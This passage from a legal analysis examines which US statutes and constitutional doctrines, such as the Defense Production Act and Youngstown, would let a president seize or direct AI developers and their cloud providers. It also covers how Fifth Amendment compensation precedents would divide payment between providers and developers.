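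The other part lets the president close, use or control facilities for wire communication, but only after he proclaims a war or a threat of war. The cables and switches that connect a data center to its users probably qualify. The accelerators, which he would need to run a model there, are harder to include because they perform calculations and the law covers transmission. A president could use this power to cut off a data center or keep its connections open, even if the provider had not refused to cooperate.

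The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, he can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The owner of blocked property keeps title to it but cannot sell or use it without a license. The act does not let the president confiscate blocked property, except from wartime enemies.

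The line between freezing property and taking it is not always clear. In January 1981, President Carter ordered American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets under the agreement that ended the hostage crisis. President Reagan ratified the orders the next month, and the Supreme Court upheld the transfers in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). But because that case concerned a foreign government's money, it would be a weak precedent for making Amazon run Anthropic's models.

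The act could affect a data center with foreign owners. Singapore's GIC will own part of Theseus Infrastructure, so a president who declared a suitable emergency could try to block dealings in Theseus's property. The president would have to tie Singapore's interest to a foreign threat, which would be difficult because Singapore's government is friendly. If the president succeeded, Anthropic would have a frozen data center, which would help a government stop a model but not keep it running.

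### The powers compared

The table shows how far each power reaches a developer, a provider that has refused nothing, and the chips or data center themselves.

| Statute | Developer | Provider that has refused nothing | Chips and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, rated orders | Yes, for services it already sells; doubtful for a new or retrained model | Yes | Use of them, while the provider keeps possession |
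| Defense Production Act, allocation | Yes, within uncertain limits | Yes, within uncertain limits | Can direct who uses them; doubtful as a way to take possession |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Can order articles and materials, then take its facilities if it refuses | Can send it an order, but cannot take its facilities unless it refuses or fails to fill the order | Only those "of such person" |
| Title 10 mobilization power | Similar, in war or when war is imminent | Same limit | Plants that can make military supplies, after a refusal |
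| Communications Act, section 706 | Its communications links | Yes, for wire facilities in war or a threat of war | Cables and switches; accelerators doubtful |
| Emergency economic powers act | Only with a foreign interest in the property | Only with a foreign interest in the property | Can freeze them, but generally cannot confiscate them |
| Former Title II of the Defense Production Act | Lapsed in 1953 | Lapsed in 1953 | Lapsed in 1953 |

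Jackson would probably have placed an ordinary rated order to a cloud provider in his strongest category, because Congress has expressly authorized such orders. For a takeover that depends on rented compute, the easiest lawful course would be to take control of the developer and send rated orders to its providers, leaving them in possession of their data centers. To seize a data center under section 3816, the government would first have to place a military order for the right kind of product, and the provider would have to refuse it, which a well-advised provider would avoid doing.

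### What the bill to renew the act would change

The main bill to renew the Defense Production Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would not add a power to seize a cloud provider. It would extend the act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order to $100,000, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in 80 seconds. The bill passed committee 41 to 0 in April. It had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

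The bill would narrow Title I in some ways. The president could use it only where "necessary" for national defense, and no longer where merely "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as confining all Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But the bill appears to add that condition only to the subsection on controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, where it also adds a one-year time limit, with a possible 180-day extension. A single rated order to Amazon for one cluster might therefore need no emergency. If Congress means to protect cloud providers from peacetime orders, it should say so in the subsection that creates the power.

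Another provision could make it harder for a provider to refuse an order. Agencies could waive or revise their regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. If "critical technologies" covered accelerators or AI services, Commerce might waive section 700.13's grounds for rejecting an order. These include the ground about regular terms of sale, which is probably a hyperscaler's best objection.

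The bill would also limit the government's ability to take over a company by buying its shares. The government could not use the act's purchasing power to acquire shares if it would then hold 15 percent or more of a company's equity. It could buy shares only in a company that could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and it would have to sell them as soon as commercially feasible. Amazon and Google would not qualify, because they can raise money privately. A small provider might qualify if it had promised a developer a data center and could not finance it.

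## Whether naming the cloud companies weakens a claim of inherent presidential power

Suppose a developer tells the Pentagon it will withdraw its models at midnight. The president wants to take over the company at once, but he has not met the conditions of any seizure statute, so he relies on the Constitution alone, as Truman did in 1952. His lawyers have drafted two orders, one naming only the developer and a second that also names Amazon, Google and the other providers whose machines the developer rents.

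An order naming only the AI developers would probably fail, because the Supreme Court rejected a very similar claim of inherent presidential power in *Youngstown*. An order that also named the cloud companies would be even harder to defend, mainly because those companies have not refused the government anything, and less because the order names more companies.

### Why a longer list is harder to defend

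Truman's order listed many steel companies because many were involved in the labor dispute. The order, which FindLaw reproduces with the justices' opinions, described a controversy between "certain companies" that made steel and some of their workers. Cloud providers would be listed because the AI developer buys computing from them, even if they were not part of any dispute. Amazon, for example, might have no quarrel with the Pentagon and might be running the military's own software when the government seized its data centers.

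The providers' machines also serve much of the economy, including the developer's rivals. If the government took over Google's and SpaceX's data centers to control Anthropic, it would also take the machines that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use to train competing models.

The list of companies also has no obvious end. The government would name Amazon because Anthropic needs Amazon's machines to run Claude. But Amazon needs electricity to run its accelerators and new chips to replace them, so the same reasoning would let the president take over a power company and then a chipmaker. Judge David Pine, who issued the first injunction in 1952, acknowledged that a nationwide steel strike could do extensive damage. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he thought it would harm the public less than recognizing a claim to "unlimited and unrestrained Executive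 power". Jackson wrote that an emergency power with no statute behind it "either has no beginning or it has no end". He objected that the companies could not learn the limits of their rights because nobody knew what powers the government would claim once it had possession, or when its possession would end.

The government could propose a practical limit, naming a supplier only if it could stop the developer's work overnight. Amazon could do so by closing Anthropic's accounts. Nvidia could not easily do so with chips it has already delivered, and most utilities have to keep serving customers who pay. Officials could draft a sensible order with this limit, but the president would have set the limit himself and could change it.

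Truman's lawyers argued that because he had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he could seize the means of supplying them with steel. Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming", since it would let a president expand his power at home by committing troops overseas. He pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies. Even in wartime, the military can lodge soldiers in private homes only as the law prescribes.

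A president today might argue that troops overseas rely on Claude, that Claude runs in an Indiana data center, and that he may therefore seize the data center. Justice Jackson would have rejected the same argument for seizing Anthropic's own offices, so the cloud provider's involvement would change little for him. It would matter more to a judge who asked how closely the property was connected to the president's command of the armed forces.

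### Whether one company or twenty makes a difference

The government could answer that the number of companies is irrelevant because Black asked only where the president's power came from. This is a fair reading of Black, but it makes seizing one company without authority as unlawful as seizing twenty, so the shorter order fails along with the longer one.

Most of Black's colleagues took a less absolute view. According to the encyclopedia article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but found the separation of powers "more complicated and flexible" than Black made it appear. He left open whether a president could seize property for a short, explicitly temporary period that would end automatically unless Congress approved. Justice Harold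 Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Tom Clark agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion. He believed that presidents have extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress has not set a procedure for dealing with it.

Counting the three dissenters, six of the nine justices either accepted some emergency power of this kind or left the question open. A judge who followed any of them could consider how many companies an order covered and for how long.

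None of the justices who ruled against Truman relied on the number of mills he had seized. Chief Justice Vinson, who dissented, relied on scale to support Truman.

### Measuring the power by the emergency

Vinson wrote in his dissent that the Court did not need to consider the seizure of a farm, a corner grocery store or even a single plant, because the country's entire basic steel production would have stopped. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett had sworn that 84 percent of certain alloy steel production was going into military items.

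Vinson also cited Lincoln, who had no statutory authority when he took over the railroad and telegraph lines leading to Washington during the Civil War. This is the closest example in the opinions to seizing a cloud provider, because telegraph companies carried other people's messages. But Lincoln faced a rebellion, which Jackson distinguished from a lawful economic dispute. Congress also confirmed the power by statute in 1862.

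Vinson measured an emergency by the production that would stop if the government did nothing. Under his approach, a larger emergency could justify a wider seizure, so a president might name every provider to show how much was at stake. But if only Anthropic has threatened to withdraw its models, Amazon's other work will continue, and taking over Amazon's whole business would not prevent a shutdown there.

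The government would also have to explain why it could not use another developer's models. In February 2026, Rozenshtein noted reports that other leading developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. He also found it hard to reconcile the claim that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk with the claim that its technology was essential to national defense. A court that followed Vinson would want sworn evidence like Lovett's, and making both claims would weaken that evidence.

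The president's case against Amazon would be stronger if Amazon itself were about to cut off a model that troops were using, because Amazon would then be causing the emergency.

### What Congress has already provided

Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark gave great weight to the fact that Congress had already legislated on the subject. Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 when Congress had let presidents seize facilities for production, transportation, communications or storage, always with limits. Typically, a president could seize a plant only if its owner had failed to meet the government's needs or negotiations with the owner had broken down. Frankfurter wrote that Congress had in effect said "You may not seize" to the president in 1947.

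Those conditions depend on what the owner has done. If the government took Amazon's data center because Anthropic had refused something, it would skip the step that Congress has usually required.

Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, but the navy, on the president's instructions, seized the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from one. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had the power to order this if Congress had passed no law. But by authorizing the seizure of ships bound for French ports, Congress had ruled out seizing ships that were leaving them.

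Section 3816, the 1948 seizure statute, raises the same problem for a cloud provider. Because it covers only companies that have refused or failed to fill an order, it implies that the president may not seize those companies' suppliers. The developer might meet that condition within hours of the president deciding to seize it. On September 13, 1918, Clark noted, the government served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company and seized it the same day. A provider that fills its orders never meets the condition, so seizing its data center falls more clearly into Jackson's weakest category than seizing the developer does.

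The TikTok law also regulates hosting companies directly, but it is much weaker evidence that Congress has withheld the power than the seizure statutes and the 1947 vote. A provider could argue that Congress knew how to regulate such companies and chose to do so only for apps under a foreign adversary's control, and only to end service. But Congress was not deciding whether a president could make Amazon serve an American developer, so the TikTok law alone probably leaves that question in Jackson's zone of twilight.

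*Revisiting Youngstown*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, disputes that Jackson's categories settle conflicts between Congress and the commander in chief. Even if the article is right, a president would have to show that a commercial data center falls within his command of the armed forces. That argument would be stronger for a copy of a model already running on the military's own systems.

### Ordering the providers to keep serving

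The president could seize the developer and only order its cloud providers to keep serving it. Amazon would keep its data centers, staff and other customers. This would avoid much of Jackson's concern about what the government might do once it had possession. It would also make the lack of a stopping point less alarming, since a power company ordered to keep the electricity on loses far less than one whose plant the government has taken.

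The president would still be giving a private company orders without a statute, which Justice Black regarded as lawmaking. Congress has also legislated on this subject in Title I of the Defense Production Act. While Title I is in force, a president who needs compute for defense has little reason to rely on the Constitution. A court would ask, as Justice Clark did in 1952, why the president had skipped the procedure Congress provided.

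If Congress let Title I lapse on December 11, the president would lose that authority, but he could also say that he was no longer bypassing a procedure. A lapse is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a vote to refuse a power, so he might then persuade a court that a service order belonged in the zone of twilight. Jackson's view of emergencies would count against the president. *Emergency Powers and the Youngstown Concurrence* (2025), a blog post whose author recently published a book on Jackson's concurrence, stresses that Jackson looked to acts of Congress for emergency power. Jackson noted that the attorney general had listed 99 such grants in 1939, and he thought Congress could easily supply more.

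A provider might also agree to the order. In 1941, Jackson, then attorney general, defended Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in California. He explained in *Youngstown* that the 1941 case was different because the company had binding contracts to supply the government, the plant held government-owned machinery and materials, and the owners had practically consented. An act of Congress also supported that seizure.

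Amazon, Google and Microsoft have military contracts too. If they consented to the order, a court might never hear the argument about breadth, because the companies best placed to make it would not sue. They would be less likely to consent to an order that took their data centers than to one that paid them to keep operating.

The president would lose little by leaving the cloud providers off his first order. Their contracts would probably require them to keep serving the developer for some time. If one stopped anyway, he could add it to the order and cite the actual interruption as the reason.

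### The 2026 tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize Trump's tariffs. They did not have to rule on inherent presidential power, because the government conceded that presidents have no such power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Lawfare points out that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone and gives the president no comparable power. A president who seized a data center for military use, however, would claim that his role as commander in chief gave him the power to do so.

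The ruling has more bearing on how judges treat scale. Chief Justice Roberts treated the breadth of Trump's claim as a reason to doubt it, in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support international agreements worth $15 trillion. Roberts thought such stakes made it less likely that Congress had handed over the power in vague language. He refused to make an exception for emergencies, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". This reasoning did not command a majority, because the other three justices who joined the ruling found the ordinary meaning of the statute sufficient.

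Roberts and Vinson therefore drew opposite conclusions from high stakes, although Roberts was interpreting a statute and Vinson was not. Lawyers defending the longer order would stress how much of the country depends on the cloud to persuade a judge who agreed with Vinson. But if they also argued that the Defense Production Act's allocation power covered the seizure, a judge who agreed with Roberts would count the same evidence against them.

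The dissenters were more willing to defer to presidents on foreign affairs, and a future administration might present control of American data centers as part of a contest with China. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that courts should not defer when presidents recast domestic economic policy as national security. One of its examples is President Biden's decision to block a Japanese company from buying U.S. Steel, reportedly against the advice of his national security adviser. The usual reasons for deference are the executive's expertise and its need for secrecy and speed. Speed might matter if officials wanted to stop a dangerous training run immediately, but it is a poor reason to control several companies' data centers for a year.

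Justice Thomas's separate dissent would probably not help the president either. An essay on the legal blog Notice & Comment explains that Thomas saw no separation-of-powers problem in the tariff statute because he does not regard imposing tariffs as a "core" legislative power. That argument concerns what Congress may delegate, and a president relying on the Constitution alone would not be using delegated power.

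Scholars disagree about where the Court is heading. In *Bonus 212*, Vladeck (2026) denies that the tariff ruling is part of a trend of reining in presidential power. An abstract in the Legal History Blog's *Sobkowski on Trump and Youngstown* (2026) describes the 2024 presidential immunity decision as a watershed for the separation of powers. Baude's *Youngstown* (2026) is a working paper on the steel case.

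*Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* argues that Chief Justice Roberts inverted Justice Jackson's premises in the immunity case but appears to have left *Youngstown*'s rules on the sources of presidential power intact. If so, the Court could protect a former president from prosecution and still order the government to return a seized data center.

### If the developer owned all its compute

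Some of these objections would disappear if the developer owned its machines, as SpaceXAI nearly does. An order to SpaceX would not involve a separate provider that had stayed out of the dispute. The company that refused an order would also own the data center, so the problem Clark saw in the *Flying Fish* case would be much smaller. The stopping-point objection would be weaker but remain, because SpaceX still needs fuel and replacement chips.

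The objection that a seizure would disrupt the wider economy depends on who else uses the machines, regardless of who owns them. Seizing Google's machines to control Google DeepMind would also affect Google's cloud customers, while seizing Amazon's Project Rainier might disrupt few users besides Anthropic. Amazon could still object that it had not refused any government request.

Even if the developer owned its compute, the president would still have to answer Black's demand for a source of authority and Jackson's warning about wars abroad. The president would also still have to follow the procedures Congress had set for seizing the developer itself.

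## Who must be paid when rented capacity is taken

The government has to pay even for a lawful seizure, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". If the government takes rented machines for its own use, the provider and the developer both lose something, but the courts might not treat both losses as losses of property.

In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the Supreme Court explained that the word "property" means a person's rights in a thing, such as the rights to possess, use and sell it. A tenant can therefore have property in a building that somebody else owns. The government normally owes the market value of whatever right it takes. If it permanently takes a company's entire interest, it does not also have to cover lost profits, lost goodwill or moving costs.

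### Steel from Allegheny and water from Niagara

Customers fared very differently in two cases from the First World War. In both, the government ordered a producer to hand over its entire output but left it in possession of its plant, and a customer lost its supply.

The first customer was Omnia, whose owners had sold machinery, structural steel and land to the Allegheny Steel Company in May 1917. Allegheny paid them partly in discounted steel plate for delivery in 1918, and Omnia had the right to 18,000 tons. In October, the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would make in 1918, told Allegheny not to fill Omnia's contract, and threatened to take over the plant if Allegheny tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

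In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court awarded Omnia nothing. Justice George Sutherland accepted that the contract was property and that the government would have had to pay for taking it, but he concluded that the government had taken only Allegheny's steel. If Allegheny had disobeyed, the government would have enforced the requisition law, not Omnia's contract. If the government had failed to pay, Allegheny could have claimed just compensation, not the contract price. The government had therefore never acquired Omnia's rights under the contract, which was "not appropriated but ended". Sutherland also worried that, on Omnia's theory, the government would have owed money on "an appalling number" of other contracts, because it had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

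The second customer, International Paper, drew water from a canal at Niagara Falls. The Niagara Falls Power Company could divert 10,000 cubic feet of water per second through the canal, and International Paper had a right, by conveyance and lease, to 730 of them. In December 1917, the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the canal could generate. His representative wrote the next day that the order was meant to cut off International Paper's water. The company's mill went without it for almost ten months, which cost the company $304,685 in overhead.

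The Court ruled for the company in *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that, once the government had sent all of the mill's water elsewhere, it was "hard to see what more the Government could do to take the use". He distinguished the steel case because Omnia had only a "collateral contract" for delivery, whereas International Paper owned its share of the water as fully as the power company owned the rest. New York law treated the company's right to the water as real estate. Three justices would have ruled for the government.

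Holmes held that the taking was still for public use even though the government had let the power company sell the electricity to private businesses on an approved list. A government that transferred Amazon's accelerators to a developer that it managed could expect the same ruling.

### Which kind of customer a developer is

A developer that lost its compute would compare itself to International Paper, and the government would compare it to Omnia. Having a fixed share of the capacity would not decide the case. Omnia argued that it had priority in "a definitely assigned portion" of Allegheny's manufacturing capacity, which sounds much like a block of reserved accelerators, and it lost. International Paper won even though no one could have distinguished its water from the power company's. The two customers had different kinds of legal rights, and a developer's rights depend on its contract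 and on state law.

A developer that leases a whole building has the best claim. In *A. W. Duckett & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1924), the Army had taken over the Bush Terminal, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay the tenant of one pier for its lease because it had taken possession of the piers themselves. Anthropic's leases at its Anthropic Direct sites put it in much the same position. Leased accelerators are not real estate, but that probably matters less since *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court applied the duty to pay to raisins as fully as to land.

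Reserved machines in a provider's data center are the hardest to classify. CoreWeave gives OpenAI whole machines and is not allowed to look at what is on them, which resembles a tenant's possession. But CoreWeave's technicians run the building and repair the hardware. In the steel case, Sutherland quoted with approval a decision about a ship that the British government requisitioned while it was on charter to a customer. The requisition ended the customer's rights, even though the customer had hired one identifiable ship. A judge could treat a reserved cluster the same way. OpenAI would have to show that it had exclusive use of particular machines and not just a promise of a certain number of working accelerators. Calling the contract a lease in its accounts would not be enough, because accounting rules do not determine who has property under state law.

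A developer that buys shared capacity as it needs it is in Omnia's position. The provider can use any suitable machine to fill the request, so no particular machine is the developer's. It is also unclear whether the government could take over a pure service contract. In a footnote to its General Motors opinion, the Court declined to say whether the government can condemn a service such as heat or light.

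A contract can also remove an otherwise valid claim to compensation. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a tenant could recover nothing if a clause in the lease ended it automatically on condemnation. A cloud provider with enough bargaining power could insist on a similar clause.

Later courts have kept the distinction between taking a contract and ending it, but they disagree about how far it goes. In *Huntleigh USA Corp. v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court relied on *Omnia* to reject a claim by an airport-screening company that lost its airline contracts when the government took over screening. The same court had ruled for property owners in *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), after Congress passed laws that overrode their contractual right to pay off federally backed mortgages early. A developer could cite *Cienega Gardens* if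 officials had set out to cancel its contract and didn't just need the machines. A weakness of that argument is that the government had also told Allegheny not to supply Omnia.

Under these precedents, Anthropic would probably have a property claim for its leased data centers and a much weaker one for most of its cloud capacity. Its move toward leases may therefore improve its chances of being paid if the government seizes the capacity it rents.

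### Taking over the contract itself

The government can also take the customer's place. In March 1916, a shipbuilder agreed to build a freighter for $831,630. By August 1917, the buyer had paid $419,500, the ship was about 19 percent complete, and prices had risen so far that it would be worth about $1.7 million on delivery. A federal shipping corporation requisitioned the ship, ordered the builder to finish it to the buyer's specifications, and paid only what remained of the original price.

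In *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's contract for a ship. The government had put itself "in the shoes of" the buyer and kept the benefit of the old price and of the money the buyer had already paid. The buyer wanted about $1.3 million, the ship's value minus the unpaid part of the price. The Court thought that too generous, because the ship was unfinished and the war made delivery uncertain. It awarded what a willing purchaser would have paid in August 1917 to take over the contract, and sent the case back for a lower court to calculate the amount.

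Justice James McReynolds disagreed in a separate opinion. He believed that the government had taken a half-paid-for ship from its builder, and that the buyer should get back only what it had spent. Under his view, a developer would get nothing for the loss of its bargain whenever the government took the machines.

Transfer restrictions could also reduce what a developer receives. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects only value that can pass from one owner to another. Amazon's standard terms bar transfers without its consent, so the government could argue that nobody would have paid to take over such a contract. OpenAI could rebut this argument more easily because it can transfer its CoreWeave contract as part of a sale of the business.

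### A $10 billion contract for capacity worth $12 billion

Suppose a developer has one year left on a contract that costs it $10 billion a year. Compute has become scarce, and the same capacity would now rent for $12 billion. The developer has paid nothing in advance, and the government wants all of the capacity for the whole year.

If the government takes over the contract, it owes the provider the agreed $10 billion. The developer can claim what a buyer would have paid for the contract, which is at most $2 billion, and somewhat less if the provider might deliver late or prices might fall. If the developer had paid $3 billion in advance, the government would owe the provider only $7 billion, and the developer's claim would rise to as much as $5 billion.

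If the government takes the data center for the year, who gets paid depends on whether the developer had a lease or only an ordinary contract. Under the formula in *Petty Motor*, a tenant receives the value of the remaining term minus the agreed rent, which is $2 billion here. The provider receives the other $10 billion, the same amount it would have earned without the taking. If the developer had only an ordinary contract, it receives nothing under *Omnia*, and the provider can claim the full market value of $12 billion, which is $2 billion more than it would have earned.

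A rated order leads to a similar result. The provider receives up to the going rate, but a developer with an ordinary contract gets nothing from the government, and the liability shield would probably keep it from recovering anything from the provider. The government must still pay a true leaseholder, even if it uses an order instead of a seizure. International Paper won its case although the requisition at Niagara was also a compulsory order, issued under a 1916 law.

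| What the government does | Provider receives | Developer can claim | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the contract | $10 billion | Up to $2 billion | Up to $12 billion |
| Takes the data center; developer has a lease | $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Takes the data center; developer has an ordinary contract | $12 billion | Nothing | $12 billion |
| Rated order; developer has an ordinary contract | Up to $12 billion | Nothing | Up to $12 billion |
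| Rated order; developer has a lease | $10 billion to $12 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion to $14 billion |

The government pays about $12 billion in nearly every case, so the classification mostly determines whether the provider or the developer gets the last $2 billion. The exception is the last row, where the government pays the provider the full market rate and a court later finds that the developer had a lease. The government may then pay for the same $2 billion twice, though it would argue that the provider was owed only $10 billion because it had already sold the year at that price.

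A developer that receives no capacity no longer owes the $10 billion. Its loss is the extra $2 billion it would need to rent the same capacity elsewhere, if it could find any.

Prices could also fall, which is quite possible over contracts that run into the 2030s. If the capacity were worth only $8 billion, the developer would gain from losing the contract. The provider would get $8 billion for machines that would have earned it $10 billion and probably could not recover the difference, because a lost contract is the same kind of indirect loss that Omnia suffered. The provider would much prefer the government to take over the contract and keep paying the old price.

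A government that only orders machines shut down may not have to pay anyone. In 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to the war effort, but it did not occupy or use the mines. The owners claimed that the government had taken their right to mine gold, and the Supreme Court ruled against them, according to FindLaw's text of *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). An order to Amazon to switch off Anthropic's accelerators would resemble the gold order much more than the requisition at Niagara.

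### Taking the machines for a few months

The government might want a cluster for only part of the time left on a developer's lease. General Motors faced a similar situation in 1942. It had a 20-year lease on a Chicago warehouse, which it had fitted out to store car parts, and the Army took about 93,000 square feet for roughly a year. A jury awarded $38,597.86, at about the rate for a long lease of an empty building. General Motors offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 moving its stock and lost more than $31,000 of fixtures. It also still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent for the year.

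The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. If the government could pay the long-term rate for a short stay, it could take only the parts of a lease it wanted and leave the tenant with a useless remainder. The right compensation was the rent that a long-term tenant would have charged a temporary occupier. Moving costs could be evidence of that rent, and the government had to pay for the fixtures separately.

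Suppose the developer in the example has a three-year lease, and the government takes the cluster for six months. The developer still owes the provider $5 billion for those months. At the long-term market rate, the government would owe the developer $6 billion. Under the General Motors rule, the government might owe considerably more, because short-term compute costs more and a developer in the middle of a training run would charge extra for moving its data and restarting elsewhere. But the developer could not recover compensation for customers it lost because its next model came out late.

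The government can avoid some of this by taking the whole remaining lease, since the Petty Motor decision excludes moving costs from compensation when it does. Lower-court judges drew opposite conclusions from the two rules, so the Supreme Court took up another warehouse case in 1950.

### Taking a business and its customers

Seizing the developer itself raises the question of what its business is worth beyond the equipment. In November 1942, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees and left one of the owners in charge, but the laundry had to stop serving the public. When the Army returned the plant more than three years later, the customers had gone elsewhere. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776 for damage to the machinery, but nothing for the lost customers.

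The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government also had to pay for any value that the customer relationships would have had to a buyer. The owners could have moved the business to another building if the Army had bought the plant outright, but it took the plant for a year at a time, so they could only wait. The company had to prove this value with solid evidence, and the value might turn out to be nothing. Justice William Douglas wrote for the dissenters that the Army had never used the customer lists and was paying for them under "a new constitutional doctrine".

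If the government seized Anthropic for a year and reserved Claude for the military, Anthropic could make a strong claim under this ruling, because its business customers can leave quickly and it could hardly build a second company in the meantime. If the government kept serving those customers, it would also have to pay, as cities do when they take over a water company and continue to run it. Amazon's claim would be weaker, because it could move many of its customers to other data centers. A small provider with one site would have a stronger claim than Amazon because, like the laundry, it would have nowhere else to serve its customers.

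### Losses while the government is in charge

A government that runs a developer may also be liable for its losses. In May 1943, President Roosevelt seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. Mine officials stayed on as agents of the government, flew the American flag and posted notices that the mines were United States property. The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 before it got its mine back in October, and a lower court awarded the company $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase that a federal board had recommended.

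In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the coal company's award of compensation by five votes to four. All nine justices agreed that the seizure was a taking, although the company's own officials had run the mine. Sawyer's telegrams a year later also left company managers in charge. Under *Pewee*, a seizure that left a developer's managers in place would probably count as a taking too.

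The justices could not agree on a rule for the losses. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four of them that a government that operates a business is entitled to the profits and must bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed cast the fifth vote but, according to the FindLaw text, thought the government should pay only for losses that its own acts had caused. He reasoned that it would otherwise have to cover the deficits of any failing railroad it needed in an emergency. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing.

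Compute is a developer's largest cost, so for a developer the disagreement between Black and Reed is mostly about who pays the cloud bill. On Black's view, a government running Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 would have borne the company's whole $567 million loss. On Reed's view, it would have borne only the part that the takeover caused, such as losses from customers leaving while the minimum payments to Google and Amazon continued. Because Black had only four votes, a developer could count on recovering no more than Reed's view allows.

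### Who can authorize the bill

In the Supreme Court's steel decision, Douglas used the duty to pay as an argument against Truman. He reasoned that seizing a plant is a taking even if it lasts only a week, so the government must pay for it. The Constitution gives the power to raise revenue to Congress, not the president, so Douglas concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure. Congress could also approve a seizure afterward, but the seizure would be unlawful until it did.

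A takeover order costs the government much more if it includes cloud providers. If the government takes control of Anthropic alone and leaves its contracts in force, Anthropic keeps paying for its compute out of its own revenue. If the government takes the data centers too, it owes rent to the providers and may also owe landlords, chip-leasing companies and any other tenants. Anthropic's compute commitments for one year total tens of billions of dollars, and they cover only part of what Amazon and Google own.

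Douglas's argument applies whatever the amount, since the president could not raise even a small sum without Congress. A large bill would still make the president's position harder to defend in practice. Government lawyers might persuade a judge that the Pentagon's existing budget covered six months in one data center, but they could not plausibly claim that Congress had already set aside the money to take over several hyperscalers.

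No other justice joined Douglas's opinion, and his argument has met some difficulties. For example, Congress now maintains a permanent Judgment Fund, which pays court judgments against the government without a new vote each time, so a president could argue that the money for compensation is already available. The likely reply is that Congress set up the fund to pay the government's legal debts, not to let presidents incur debts of any size.

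In the Niagara case, the government's lawyers also tried to avoid paying by arguing that Congress had never authorized the requisition. Holmes gave this argument "scant consideration" because the government had needed the power in wartime, had got it, and had raised the doubt only when asked to pay. He then accepted the 1916 law as sufficient authority. A government that had used a provider's machines for a year could expect a court to be similarly dismissive if it called its own seizure unlawful. But Holmes's reasoning would not help a president if the provider sued on the first day, when a judge could still stop the seizure.

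Douglas also had "no doubt" that Congress could condemn an entire industry to keep the peace between companies and workers. The law professor Josh Blackman doubts this in *Justice Douglas on Public Purpose and Federal Eminent Domain in Youngstown* (2015), drawing on William Baude's work on the limits of federal power to condemn property. The Constitution gives Congress no general power to condemn property, so Congress has to justify each condemnation as a means of carrying out some other power. Blackman thinks the power to seize every steel mill in the country indefinitely is too great to imply in this way, and that Congress could not give the president a power it lacked. The Supreme Court has accepted federal condemnation since the 1870s, so the objection would probably not stop the government from taking a single data center that the military needed. It would be stronger against a law that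 let the president take over the whole cloud industry.

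## Who else would be disrupted

Compensation rules mostly concern owners and tenants. Many others depend on the same data centers without owning or leasing any part of them, including the provider's other customers, businesses that build products on the developer's models, government agencies and lenders. How badly a takeover would hurt them depends mostly on who shares the machines and whether the machines keep running.

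### Which AI clusters are separate

Some AI clusters have a site to themselves. Amazon's Project Rainier appears to serve mainly Anthropic, and Theseus will build data centers for Anthropic alone. A government takeover of one of these sites would not disrupt an airline's booking system, because the airline's servers are somewhere else.

Other clusters occupy part of a larger data center. CoreWeave gives OpenAI whole machines, so no other customer's files should be on them, but other customers may have machines in the same building. They would share its power supply, cooling, network links and technicians. Officials could take control of OpenAI's machines without touching other customers' files, but if they closed the building, those customers' machines would go offline too.

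Capacity that customers share is the hardest to separate. A provider may run several customers' jobs on one machine, or assign a machine to one customer and then to another an hour later. If the machines that serve Claude through a provider's platform work this way, an order to hand over "the machines running Claude" would cover different machines at different times.

The damage would also be limited if a government took only accelerators, because most websites, payrolls and databases run on ordinary processors. The seizure would mainly displace other AI users, such as a startup training its own model or a hospital using AI to read scans.

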